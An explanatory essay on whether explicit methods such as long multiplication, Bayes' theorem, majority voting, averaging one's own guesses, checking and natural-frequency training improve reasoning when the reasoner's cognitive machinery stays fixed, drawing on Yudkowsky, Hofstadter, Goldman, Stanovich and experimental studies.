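# Can Better Methods Improve Reasoning When the Mind That Uses Them Stays the Same?

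## What is fixed in a reasoner and what a method can change

Long multiplication is a written procedure for multiplying two numbers that are too large to multiply in the head. Someone who cannot work out 47 × 86 mentally can do it on paper. She multiplies 47 by 6 and writes 282, multiplies 47 by 80 and writes 3,760, then adds the two lines to get 4,042. Her brain has not changed, but with this method she never needs to keep in mind more than the product of two single digits and a carry.

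People have invented many such procedures for work harder than arithmetic, including probability theory for reasoning under uncertainty, scientific method for testing ideas against the world, formal logic, checklists and deliberate habits of reflection. The people who use them have brains much like those of the first farmers. How can a method improve the output of cognitive machinery that it does not alter, how large are the gains, and where do they stop? "Cognitive machinery" here means the built-in processes for perceiving, remembering, inferring and choosing, which a reasoner cannot rewrite at will. A "method" is an explicit, learnable procedure for how to think. Writers in AI, philosophy and psychology have all distinguished between the two, though they draw the line in slightly different places.

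### Five levels

The most detailed version comes from a December 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote it during an argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how fast an artificial intelligence could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky began with the steps that come before anyone designs a bridge. Evolution builds brains, people with those brains come up with science, scientists work out gravity, and engineers use what the scientists found. He sorted this chain into five levels and admitted that the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary. The last column below applies his scheme to the multiplication.

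| Level | What belongs to it | Yudkowsky's example | In the case of 47 × 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the brain | Natural selection | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | Neural circuitry, mostly opaque to its owner | The visual cortex | Recognising digits, retrieving facts from memory |
| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to discover | Science, mathematics | The procedure of long multiplication |
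| Knowledge | What people have found out | How gravity works | 6 × 7 = 42 |
| Object level | The actual problem | Building a bridge | Finding the product |

Yudkowsky's top level, the "metacognitive" level, is whatever process designs the mind in the first place. For humans that process is natural selection, and for an AI it is the programmers and perhaps, later, the AI itself. Psychologists use "metacognition" differently, to mean watching and judging one's own thinking, which is called self-monitoring from here on. A student who notices that she forgot to carry the 4 is monitoring herself. In Yudkowsky's scheme, she does this with her cognitive level and some metaknowledge, without affecting the metacognitive level.

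Methods, then, sit one step below the circuitry that runs them. Yudkowsky's sceptical claim is that the influence runs almost entirely downwards: with science and probability theory people instruct a brain, and the instructions barely alter the brain that receives them. "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry," as he put it. Elsewhere in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book he makes the point with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

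P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that one coin in ten in a jar has two heads and the rest are fair. A coin drawn at random lands heads three times in a row. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it has two heads is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125), or about 47 per cent. Anyone who knows school arithmetic can learn to do this calculation. But Yudkowsky observes that inventing the theorem did not make its inventor a Bayesian, meaning a creature whose beliefs change as the theorem requires. He had neither the knowledge nor the power to rewrite himself. He could use the theorem to calculate, but when he did not, he formed hunches the same way as everyone else.

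Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think that the circuitry matters more than people suppose. Advising a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment does not help it, though the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Early AI programmers entered facts by hand into semantic networks (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links), but in his view this produced nothing that deserved to be called intelligence. He adds that no available training in rationality can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, although the genetic differences between the two are minor. People miss this, he thinks, because they can introspect on their knowledge and methods but not on how the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, stores anything.

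The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that methods are useless without a brain that can use them, but much weaker evidence that methods do little for a brain that can. When a result needs both, asking which contributed more is like asking whether a field's area comes from its length or its width. The comparison varies the brain and holds the advice constant. One could equally hold the brain constant and vary the advice, by comparing a modern engineer with an equally gifted person of ten thousand years ago. The whole difference would then come from accumulated knowledge and method.

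Yudkowsky largely grants this. He writes that innovations such as writing and science are powerful enough to shape the course of human history, and that science and professional specialisation changed the rate of progress while human cognition stayed roughly constant. His forecast about AI systems that rewrite themselves also depends on this premise. He doubts that methods change the reasoner deeply, but hardly doubts that they change the results. Hanson replied to the post that almost anything new can be described as either unprecedented or another case of something familiar, depending on the abstractions one picks, and that the real issue is which abstractions are most relevant. The same caution applies to the five levels. They are useful if the line between circuitry and method predicts where gains appear and where they stop, which is an empirical question.

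### The protected level

In computing, an interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. Yudkowsky describes the human brain as a protected interpreter that stays the same while the sciences and technologies it reads and applies accumulate, each helping with the next. A "protected level" is the part of a system that does the interpreting or improving and is not changed by the results.

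Every act of learning changes something in the brain, so "not changed" has to be defined carefully. When a critic raised this in 2008, Yudkowsky answered that by constant brains he meant brains with constant rules of adaptation. In such a brain, the connections between neurons can change, but not the procedure by which they change.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a similar argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in passages reproduced in the Rutgers course notes *Lecture 6 Quotes*. He writes that people change their own mental rules, and even the rules for changing them, but that these are all "software rules". The lowest-level rules do not change, because neurons keep working in the same simple way whatever the person is thinking about. He compares this with LISP, a programming language in which a program can edit its own structure. Such a program appears to rewrite itself,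 but one level down the only program running is the LISP interpreter, and the edits are changes to its data. Similarly, the two hands in M. C. Escher's lithograph appear to draw each other, but Escher drew them both.

In these passages, Hofstadter calls the neurons an "inviolate substrate". Peter Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) uses a similar phrase, "inviolate level", for something that Suber's game Nomic lacks. Nomic's players may amend every rule, even those marked "immutable", which they must first convert into mutable rules. But people still have to read and apply the rules, and no amendment can alter the players' minds, so a system with no protected rules can still depend on readers it cannot amend.

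Hofstadter's inviolate substrate is only partly the same thing as Yudkowsky's protected level. Hofstadter holds fixed the way neurons operate, which is compatible with enormous differences in the minds built on them, including the chimpanzee's, whereas Yudkowsky holds fixed the part that learns, searches and chooses. Yudkowsky draws the distinction himself when he imagines an AI that can redesign itself down to its machine code. The machine code, and the laws of physics beneath it, would still be a protected level "of a sort", but nothing protected would be doing the improving. A fixed level that only supports a mind may constrain it very little. Any limits on what methods can do for people are more likely to come from the fixed part that has to understand the method, remember it and notice when to use it.

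### Basic processes, dispositions and mindware

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman distinguished processes from methods in a 1986 book. According to the summary in the National Humanities Center's *Fellows' Books*, its main thesis is that logic, probability theory and the analysis of language cannot by themselves settle what rational or justified belief is, and that philosophers must also look at how the mind works. On Goldman's account, basic processes are built into the mind, and people acquire methods on top of them. He judges both by their reliability, which is the proportion of the beliefs they produce that are true. Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, points out that for Goldman, discovering that a basic process is unreliable need not leave people ignorant, because one can still recommend a remedy.

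Hatfield disputes the idea that the fixed part of a reasoner can be evaluated on its own. Goldman had cited work by Lee Ross and his colleagues on people who kept an unfounded confidence in their ability to judge suicide notes, and had explained such persistence partly by a spontaneous search of memory for whatever fits a new belief. Whether such a search helps or harms a person's reasoning depends on whether the beliefs already in memory are mostly true. The same problem arises for perception once it produces beliefs. Built-in machinery may be enough for seeing a round shape, but believing that one sees a dinner plate requires the learned concept of a dinner plate.

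Hatfield goes further, likening the human learner to a general-purpose machine whose reliability depends on its programming, which culture supplies. He then borrows from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz the view that there is no human cognitive architecture apart from culture. On this account, culture began to develop before *Homo sapiens* had finished evolving, so human beings are born mentally unformed and need a culture to form them. Alan Turing expressed a similar view in 1950, when he supposed that a child's brain contains little mechanism and many blank sheets (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Yudkowsky takes close to the opposite view, emphasizing the brain's hidden circuitry.

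Hatfield's objection weakens Goldman's scoring project more than it weakens the idea of a protected level. A general-purpose computer also has fixed circuits, and Hatfield accepts that the basic architecture must be able to take in its cultural programming. I think a critic of Yudkowsky should say that Hatfield does establish a point about baselines.

The untrained group in any study of training has already learned many concepts and procedures, so the study compares people who know more methods with people who know fewer.

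The psychologist Keith Stanovich divides the reasoner into three parts. Processing capacity is how much a mind can hold and manipulate at once, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure. Reflective dispositions are tendencies such as stopping to think, looking for alternatives and weighing evidence before settling on a view. "Mindware" is the stock of learned rules and knowledge, including logic, probability and scientific method. In his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, Stanovich argued that skill in rational thinking is surprisingly independent of intelligence. Someone with ample capacity may never have learned the relevant rule (a mindware gap), or may have contaminated mindware, such as belief in a conspiracy theory or in get-rich-quick schemes.

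Mindware corresponds closely to Goldman's methods and to Yudkowsky's metaknowledge. The dispositions have no clear counterpart in either scheme, but they matter a good deal here because a person can know Bayes' theorem, have the capacity to apply it, and never think of doing so. Teaching her the theorem again would not help, but a habit of pausing or a form that requires a calculation might, without increasing her processing capacity.

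### Normative standards

To say that a method improves reasoning, one needs a standard of better and worse. Stanovich ran into this problem in the 1990s when he cited a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores, as a sign that intelligent people can be irrational. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent believed in astrology, 51 per cent in biorhythms (supposed cycles that govern a person's mood and performance from birth) and 56 per cent in visitors from other planets. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that nobody had conclusively disproved any of these beliefs, and that people could easily apply the label "irrational" to anyone who disagreed with them. Stanovich replied that he was judging how people had weighed the arguments and evidence, not the conclusion they had reached.

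His reply appeals to a normative standard, a rule for what correct reasoning would be, whether or not anyone reasons that way. Bayes' theorem can serve as such a standard, making 47 per cent the right answer about the coin even if nobody does the calculation. It can also serve as a method, a series of steps that someone carries out on paper. These two roles are easy to confuse. People whose hunches depart from the standard may still be able to follow the steps, and finding the steps laborious is no reason to reject the standard.

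Goldman's standard of reliability counts true beliefs instead of checking whether reasoning follows a rule. He adds power, roughly the range of questions a thinker can answer correctly, and speed. Improving one can worsen another. A slow, careful procedure may raise the share of correct answers but reduce the number of questions a thinker gets through in a day, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the answers are for.

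### Three readings of the question

"Can better methods improve reasoning?" has at least three readings, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

On the narrowest reading, the question is whether people give better answers on the tasks that a method targets. The test is to compare their performance on those tasks with and without the method. Long multiplication plainly passes, and a method can pass without any change in the reasoner's mental machinery.

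A more ambitious reading of the question is whether learning a method makes someone a better reasoner in general, on problems the method wasn't designed for and without being prompted to use it. People hope for this from courses in statistics or critical thinking, though not from long multiplication. Testing that hope requires giving students unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky's remark about the inventor of Bayes' theorem casts doubt on whether methods improve reasoning in this broad sense, but not in the narrow one.

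Another question is whether a method can raise a reasoner's ceiling by letting them do something that no amount of time and effort would have let them do before. Much depends on what counts as part of the reasoner. With practice, many people could learn to multiply 47 by 86 in their heads. Hardly anyone could multiply two fifty-digit numbers that way, but with enough paper and patience they could do it using the schoolbook procedure. The ceiling has risen enormously if the paper counts as part of the reasoner, but it may not have moved if only the person counts. Hatfield says something similar about eyesight. Laboratory measurements can establish which wavelengths of light the eye fails to tell apart, but he thinks they are unlikely to reveal a limit in principle that instruments could not overcome.

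Reasoning may be harder to extend this way than eyesight. An ordinary person can work out the fifty-digit product because somebody has already found a procedure that breaks it into small enough steps. For many problems nobody has such a procedure, and finding one is the hard part. Yudkowsky's example of Einstein illustrates this. A physics student can learn relativity from a textbook and calculate with it correctly, but may still be unable to produce the next theory of that kind.

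## How unchanged machinery can produce better answers

In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine. A Turing machine, which he modelled on a clerk calculating with pencil and paper, has a limited number of internal states, an endless tape with room for one symbol in each square, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. A machine whose table covers only addition can only add. The universal machine's table lets it read the description of another machine off the tape and imitate that machine step by step. Someone can therefore make it multiply by writing the description of a multiplying machine on the tape, without changing its rules.

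The fixed part can be very simple. In 1962 Marvin Minsky published a universal machine with seven states and four symbols. With enough tape and time, it can run any program a modern computer can run, although there are problems no program can solve. Simple, unalterable machinery therefore does not by itself tightly limit what a system can work out.

A universal machine needs more time and memory than the machine it imitates. For each step, it has to look up the other machine's rule, find the right place in its data and record the result. Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966 that a well-designed universal machine can reproduce T steps of another machine in at most a constant multiple of T log T steps. For a program that runs for a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the slowdown is at most about 20 times a constant that depends on the imitated machine. Memory use grows by a constant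 factor, plus the space needed to store that machine's description.

A person following a textbook procedure is in much the same position, but with more overhead. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions. At three seconds a step, this takes more than four hours.

### What writing relieves

Writing on paper reduces how much a person has to keep in mind at once and preserves her intermediate results. In her head she would lose them within seconds unless she rehearsed them, but on paper they survive interruptions, so a calculation can run for days. (Language models that write out intermediate steps benefit for a similar reason.) She or someone else can also review the written record later.

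Having paper to write on does not help a person notice that a procedure applies. This problem does not arise for the universal machine, because somebody else has put the program on its tape.

Paper also doesn't ensure that she follows the procedure correctly. If she gets each step right 999 times in 1,000, and her slips are independent, her chance of getting through 5,000 steps without an error is 0.999^5000, or less than 1 per cent. If she slipped only once in a million steps, it would be 99.5 per cent. She can't become a thousand times more careful just by deciding to, but she can repeat the calculation, ask other people to do it, or test the answer in some other way. Each of these can produce an answer more reliable than the individual attempts behind it.

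### Majority votes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five people answer it independently, each with probability 0.7 of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three people are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. So a committee of five people who are each right 70 per cent of the time is right 83.7 per cent of the time, though none of them has learned anything. A committee of 25 such people is right about 98 per cent of the time.

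By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each person is wrong more often than right. If each person is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right only 31.7 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 about 15 per cent. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote helps only if individual accuracy is better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. If five people all copy their answer from the same website, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

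For one person voting with herself, both conditions are harder to meet than they look. The result depends on her chance of being right on each question, which can differ widely from her average. Suppose she has a 95 per cent chance on two-thirds of the questions and a 20 per cent chance on the rest, where she tends to fall for a trap. Her average is 70 per cent. If she answers each question five times and takes the majority, she becomes almost certain to be right on the easy questions, but her accuracy on the trap questions drops to about 6 per cent. Her overall score is then 68.5 per cent, slightly lower than if she had answered once.

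Real people seem to do better than this, but not by much. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge whether the photographs in each of 80 pairs showed the same person, and repeated the test with the same pairs for a total of three rounds. Accuracy was about 81 per cent in each round. People answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and the researchers averaged the ratings instead of counting votes. Averaging each person's own three ratings gave 84.0 per cent accuracy, while averaging ratings from three different people gave 88.5 per cent.

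Three independent answers, each with an 81 per cent chance of being right, would have produced a correct majority about 91 per cent of the time. The actual figure was lower because people tended to repeat their answers. They were right in all three rounds for 65.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 54 per cent if their answers had been independent. They were also wrong in all three rounds for a smaller group of pairs, and combining the same person's three answers could not have corrected those errors.

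Voting can also produce answers that contradict each other. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts judging whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. One expert says yes to all three. Another says yes only to the first, and the third says yes only to the second. Each expert is consistent, but the majority answers are not. A majority says the gases will pass the level, and a majority says the ocean will be ice-free if they do, but a majority also says it won't be ice-free. Medians and averages can be inconsistent in the same way. For example, the combined estimate of GDP may not equal the combined estimate of the number of workers times the combined estimate of output per worker. Anyone combining answers to connected questions therefore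 has to choose which questions to put to a vote and derive the other answers from the results.

### Averages

The classic case for estimating quantities is Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair who had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.75 per cent above the true weight of 1,198. Dietrich and List note that the typical visitor was much further off.

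How much averaging helps depends on how errors are related. Suppose that individual errors have standard deviation σ and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The sum of n estimates then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.6, a single estimate has a variance of 100, the average of five has 68, and the average of infinitely many has 60. The table shows the corresponding standard deviations alongside those for independent errors.

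| Estimates averaged | Standard deviation if ρ = 0 | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

Two independent estimates are better than a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.6.

The formula also leaves out any bias that all the estimates share. If every estimate is 5 too high on top of its individual error, the shared bias adds 5n to the sum of n estimates, and dividing by n gives back the 5. More estimates make the average more stable, but it settles on a number that is 5 too high.

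In 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container, with a prize of €100,000 for the closest guess. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed all 1.2 million guesses. Because some people guessed enormous numbers, the ordinary average was at least 346 per cent too high every year. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, did far better with the same guesses. In 2013 it was 19 per cent too low and closer than 90 per cent of the individual guesses. But in 2015, when there were 22,186 objects, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278, which was 86 per cent too high and closer than only about half of the individual guesses.

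### Asking the same person twice

Other people bring different knowledge as well as different errors, so a purer test of method is to have one person guess twice, with no new information, and average the two guesses. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tried this in 2008 with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants answered them all, then unexpectedly had to give a second, different answer to each, some immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), following a plan they had registered in advance. The errors below are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points.

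| Experiment | People | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of average | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

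In all four groups the second guess was worse than the first, yet the average was better than either. So people were not looking up answers or thinking harder between guesses. People evidently don't use everything they know in one answer, and averaging in a second, even a slightly worse one, adds some of what they left out. But the gain is small. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group, averaging reduced the squared error from 555 to 508, which corresponds to reducing the miss from about 23.6 percentage points to about 22.5.

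Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to increase the gain by making the second guess less like the first. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, and the first guesses were typically off by about 131 years. Half the students then guessed again, and averaging their two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong and think of reasons why before guessing again (a version of "consider the opposite"). Averaging improved their accuracy by 4.1 points, although 12 of the 50 did worse. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

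Herzog and Hertwig attribute the differences to how often the two guesses fell on either side of the true date. If the truth is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, which misses by 5. Guesses landed on opposite sides 7.9 per cent of the time when students just repeated the task, 13.6 per cent when they looked for reasons they might be wrong, and 17.6 per cent when the second guess came from someone else.

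Later work supports the basic effect more than it supports the special instructions. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, report that other researchers reanalysed the Basel data with different measures of accuracy and reached different conclusions about whether the instructions helped. In their own experiment, 285 people estimated quantities such as animals' lifespans and brain weights. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the first guess on 52 to 54 per cent of items, depending on the group. On this measure, people given special instructions did not do significantly better than those without them. Another person's guess was still more useful than one's own second guess.

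The way someone arrives at a second guess can even turn the gain from averaging into a loss. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) asked some people to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before making a second. Herzog and Hertwig's instructions include the same question, but only as something to think about. Across nine studies with 8,465 people, having to answer it made people more likely to move further in the direction their first guess had already gone. For most questions with moderate answers, this shrank the benefit of averaging, and sometimes removed or reversed it, but answering the question helped when the correct answer was extreme.

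Gaertig and Simmons illustrate the problem with a person whose guesses vary around the correct value of 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and whose first guess is 62. If her second guess is a fresh draw from the same distribution, it will probably be lower, and the average of the two guesses will beat her first 64 per cent of the time. If she instead treats 62 as her best estimate and moves away from it in a random direction, her second guess adds no new information about the correct value, and the average beats her first guess only 44 per cent of the time.

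Diversity can also make the average worse if it makes the extra guess much less accurate. The variance formula was for estimates that are equally good. If a first guess has an error with standard deviation 10, and a second has an unrelated error with standard deviation 20, the variance of their average is (100 + 400)/4 = 125, compared with 100 for the first guess alone. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, found something like this when they asked people to make their second guess as a friend with very different views would. In their first experiment, the correlation between people's two guesses fell from 0.74 to 0.33. Answering as the friend helped on hard questions, where first guesses were far from the truth, but on easy ones it moved good answers away from the truth.

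At the other extreme, some people's answers vary too little for averaging to help. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, had people estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. Without training, averaging a person's own answers helped. After twelve practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, and averaging their own answers no longer helped, but averaging across different people still did.

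The casino guesses give the best measure of how much averaging one person's guesses can help. Van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into a bias shared by the whole population, a bias particular to the person, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes the personal biases. In their data, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of noise, which corresponds to ρ = 2/3 in the formula above. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person is then as accurate as averaging 1/ρ = 1.5 guesses from different people. Their direct estimates, after removing the effect of learning between guesses, were between 1.46 and 1.57.

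Waiting longer between guesses might lower ρ, but the evidence is mixed. Vul and Pashler found a larger gain over the first guess after three weeks, while Steegen and colleagues found almost the same gain with and without the delay. At the casino, the correlation between a player's first two guesses was over 0.8 for guesses submitted together and about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. The benefit of averaging rose from 16–18 per cent to about 30 per cent, though players chose their own delays. In a second experiment with faces, Carragher and Hancock spaced the three rounds a week apart and saw no clear extra benefit, but the correlations between a person's ratings were also nearly as high as in a single session (0.65 to 0.68, against 0.68 to 0.75). This fits the formula, in which a delay helps only if it makes the errors less alike.

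Anyone can average their own estimates with a pencil, but people may not think to do it. According to *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014), it is unclear whether and when people combine their own estimates without prompting. Players at the casino improved as they made more guesses, but by less than they would have by averaging the guesses they had already made.

### Checking

Voting and averaging treat every answer alike, whereas checking tries to tell good answers from bad ones, which is often easier than producing a good one. Someone looking for the factors of 2,021 by trying prime numbers in order will fail thirteen times before reaching 43, but can check that 43 × 47 = 2,021 with a single multiplication.

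Suppose that answers are right with probability p, and that a checker accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Out of all answers, a fraction pa are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 30 per cent of someone's answers are right (p = 0.3), and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the right answers (a = 0.9) and 20 per cent of the wrong ones (b = 0.2). Of 1,000 answers, 300 are right and the checker accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 140 of the 700 wrong ones. So 270 of the 410 accepted answers, or 66 per cent, are right. A majority vote would not help someone this unreliable, because on a two-way question, five independent answers, each with a 30 per cent chance of being right, produce a correct majority only 16 per cent of the time.

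The formula is Bayes' theorem with acceptance as the evidence. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b. Here the odds start at 3 to 7 and are multiplied by 4.5. If b = a, the odds don't change, however strict the checker is. For example, rejecting half of all answers at random leaves the same proportion of right ones among the rest. If b is greater than a, accepted answers are less likely to be right than unchecked ones.

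The drawback is that the check rejects 590 answers. If the person gives up on those questions, she is more reliable but answers fewer questions, which in Alvin Goldman's terms is a loss of power. If she tries again until something passes, she needs about 2.4 attempts per accepted answer on average. Retrying is risky on questions she can never answer correctly. There p = 0, so the formula gives 0, and any answer that eventually passes will be wrong because she never produces a right one for the check to select.

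Repeated checking helps less when the checks share the same errors. A second check with the same rates and independent errors would raise the 66 per cent to about 90. But a person checking her own work rarely makes independent errors. Suppose that half of her wrong answers are slips, which she accepts on review only 10 per cent of the time, and the other half come from a misunderstanding, which she accepts 90 per cent of the time, as often as right answers. One review raises the accuracy of the answers she accepts from 30 to about 44 per cent. Further reviews remove nearly all the remaining slips but don't help her tell the misunderstandings from right answers, so her accuracy levels off at about 46 per cent.

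The same problem affects good mechanical checks. Before calculators, people often checked multiplication by "casting out nines", which means adding up the digits of each number until only one digit is left. To check 47 × 86, 47 gives 11 and then 2, 86 gives 14 and then 5, and 2 × 5 = 10 gives 1. The product should also give 1, and 4,042 does. If the person checking does the sums properly, every correct answer passes, and a random wrong one passes only about one time in nine. But an answer with two digits swapped, such as 4,402, passes every time, because swapping digits does not change their sum. The rate b is an average over the errors a person makes, so a check that is excellent for one person can be nearly useless for another.

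A flawed mind can correct itself only where its checking errors differ from its original errors. It does not need a better brain for this, or even a more reliable method. A pupil who thinks that fractions are added by adding the tops and the bottoms will work out 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5. She will get the same answer each time she repeats the calculation, so a majority vote among her answers will not reveal the mistake. But if she compares 2/5 with 1/2, she may notice that the total is smaller than one of the numbers she added. This check uses knowledge that played no part in the mistake. If she cannot compare fractions either, she will need a calculator, a textbook or another person.

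## Teaching people probability and statistics

A teacher can give the right rule to a pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how much teaching people the rules of probability and statistics improves their reasoning. They have tested people after 25-minute lessons and after years of graduate school, with problems about medical diagnoses, baseball players and world politics.

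### One diagnosis, worked twice

A forty-year-old woman has a routine mammogram, and the result is positive. One per cent of women in her position have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women who have it and for 9.6 per cent of women who do not. How likely is it that she has cancer?

Let H stand for cancer and E for a positive result. Bayes' theorem divides by P(E), the overall probability of a positive result, which has to include the women with cancer and the women without it:

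P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

= (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8 per cent

Out of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive results, 8 of them from women with cancer, and 8/103 is again 7.8 per cent.

Most people guess far too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite an earlier survey in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70 and 80 per cent. Two simple mistakes produce answers in that range. One is to assume that because 80 per cent of women with cancer test positive, 80 per cent of women who test positive have cancer. The other is to subtract the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate, which gives 80 − 9.6 = 70.4 per cent.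 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found both mistakes in their students' written workings.

A reader who has the counts 8 and 95 needs only one addition and one division. A reader who has the percentages must also subtract 1 per cent from 100 per cent and do two multiplications, all with fractions. She has more chances to make a mistake, and she has to know which numbers to multiply.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. They accepted an answer only if both the number and the working matched the theorem, though they allowed errors in the final division. Students reasoned correctly 16 per cent of the time when the problems gave probabilities and 46 per cent of the time when they gave counts, with no teaching in between.

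Whole numbers produce this gain only when they are counts from a single group in which the disease is as common as it is in the population being tested. Psychologists call such counts "natural frequencies". Suppose a hospital instead tests 1,000 women who have cancer and 1,000 who do not, and gets 800 positives in the first group and 96 in the second. Dividing 800 by the total of 896 positives gives an 89 per cent chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. That is much too high for a woman at a routine screening, because half the women in the hospital's sample have cancer and far fewer of those at a routine screening do.

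Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that natural frequencies help because people evolved to learn from events as they met them, one after another, long before anyone invented percentages. Easier arithmetic could also explain their results. The 8 in "8 out of 1,000" already reflects how rare the disease is, whereas the 80 in "80 per cent" does not, so whoever wrote the problem has done part of the calculation. In a second study they worded percentages either as one person's chances or as proportions of a group. Both wordings require the same arithmetic, and group proportions produced no more correct reasoning (60 solutions, against 66 for one person's chances), even though they might seem closer to experience.

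### Learning to make the counts

If readers need someone else to convert the numbers, the method has improved the presentation more than their reasoning. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (2023) distinguishes giving people natural frequencies, which may help them see the answer, from training them to convert percentages into natural frequencies themselves. Someone who uses this method to start from percentages and imagine 1,000 patients does six operations, one more than the formula requires. But each step gives her a number of people, so she can notice if it makes no sense.

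Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared the two kinds of lesson in 2001, using computer tutorials that took less than two hours. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' formula, and the other taught them to turn the probabilities into counts. The review *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reports that people solved about 60 per cent of problems after the formula lesson, but only about 20 per cent five weeks later. After the lesson on counts they solved 75 to 90 per cent, and the improvement lasted.

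Other studies have found the same forgetting, though not the same results on the first test. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students either the theorem or one of three ways of laying out counts (tables, grids or trees). All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2023 review, describes a gap of nearly three to one after two months. A likely reason is that people who remember only part of a formula cannot easily tell what they have forgotten, whereas people who remember only "imagine 1,000 people" can work out the rest from the question.

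Still, most people get these problems wrong even when they are given counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that 24 per cent of people solved the problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4 per cent when given probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Kaplan and Du tried to repeat the effect with students in a statistics class and found no benefit from changing the format.

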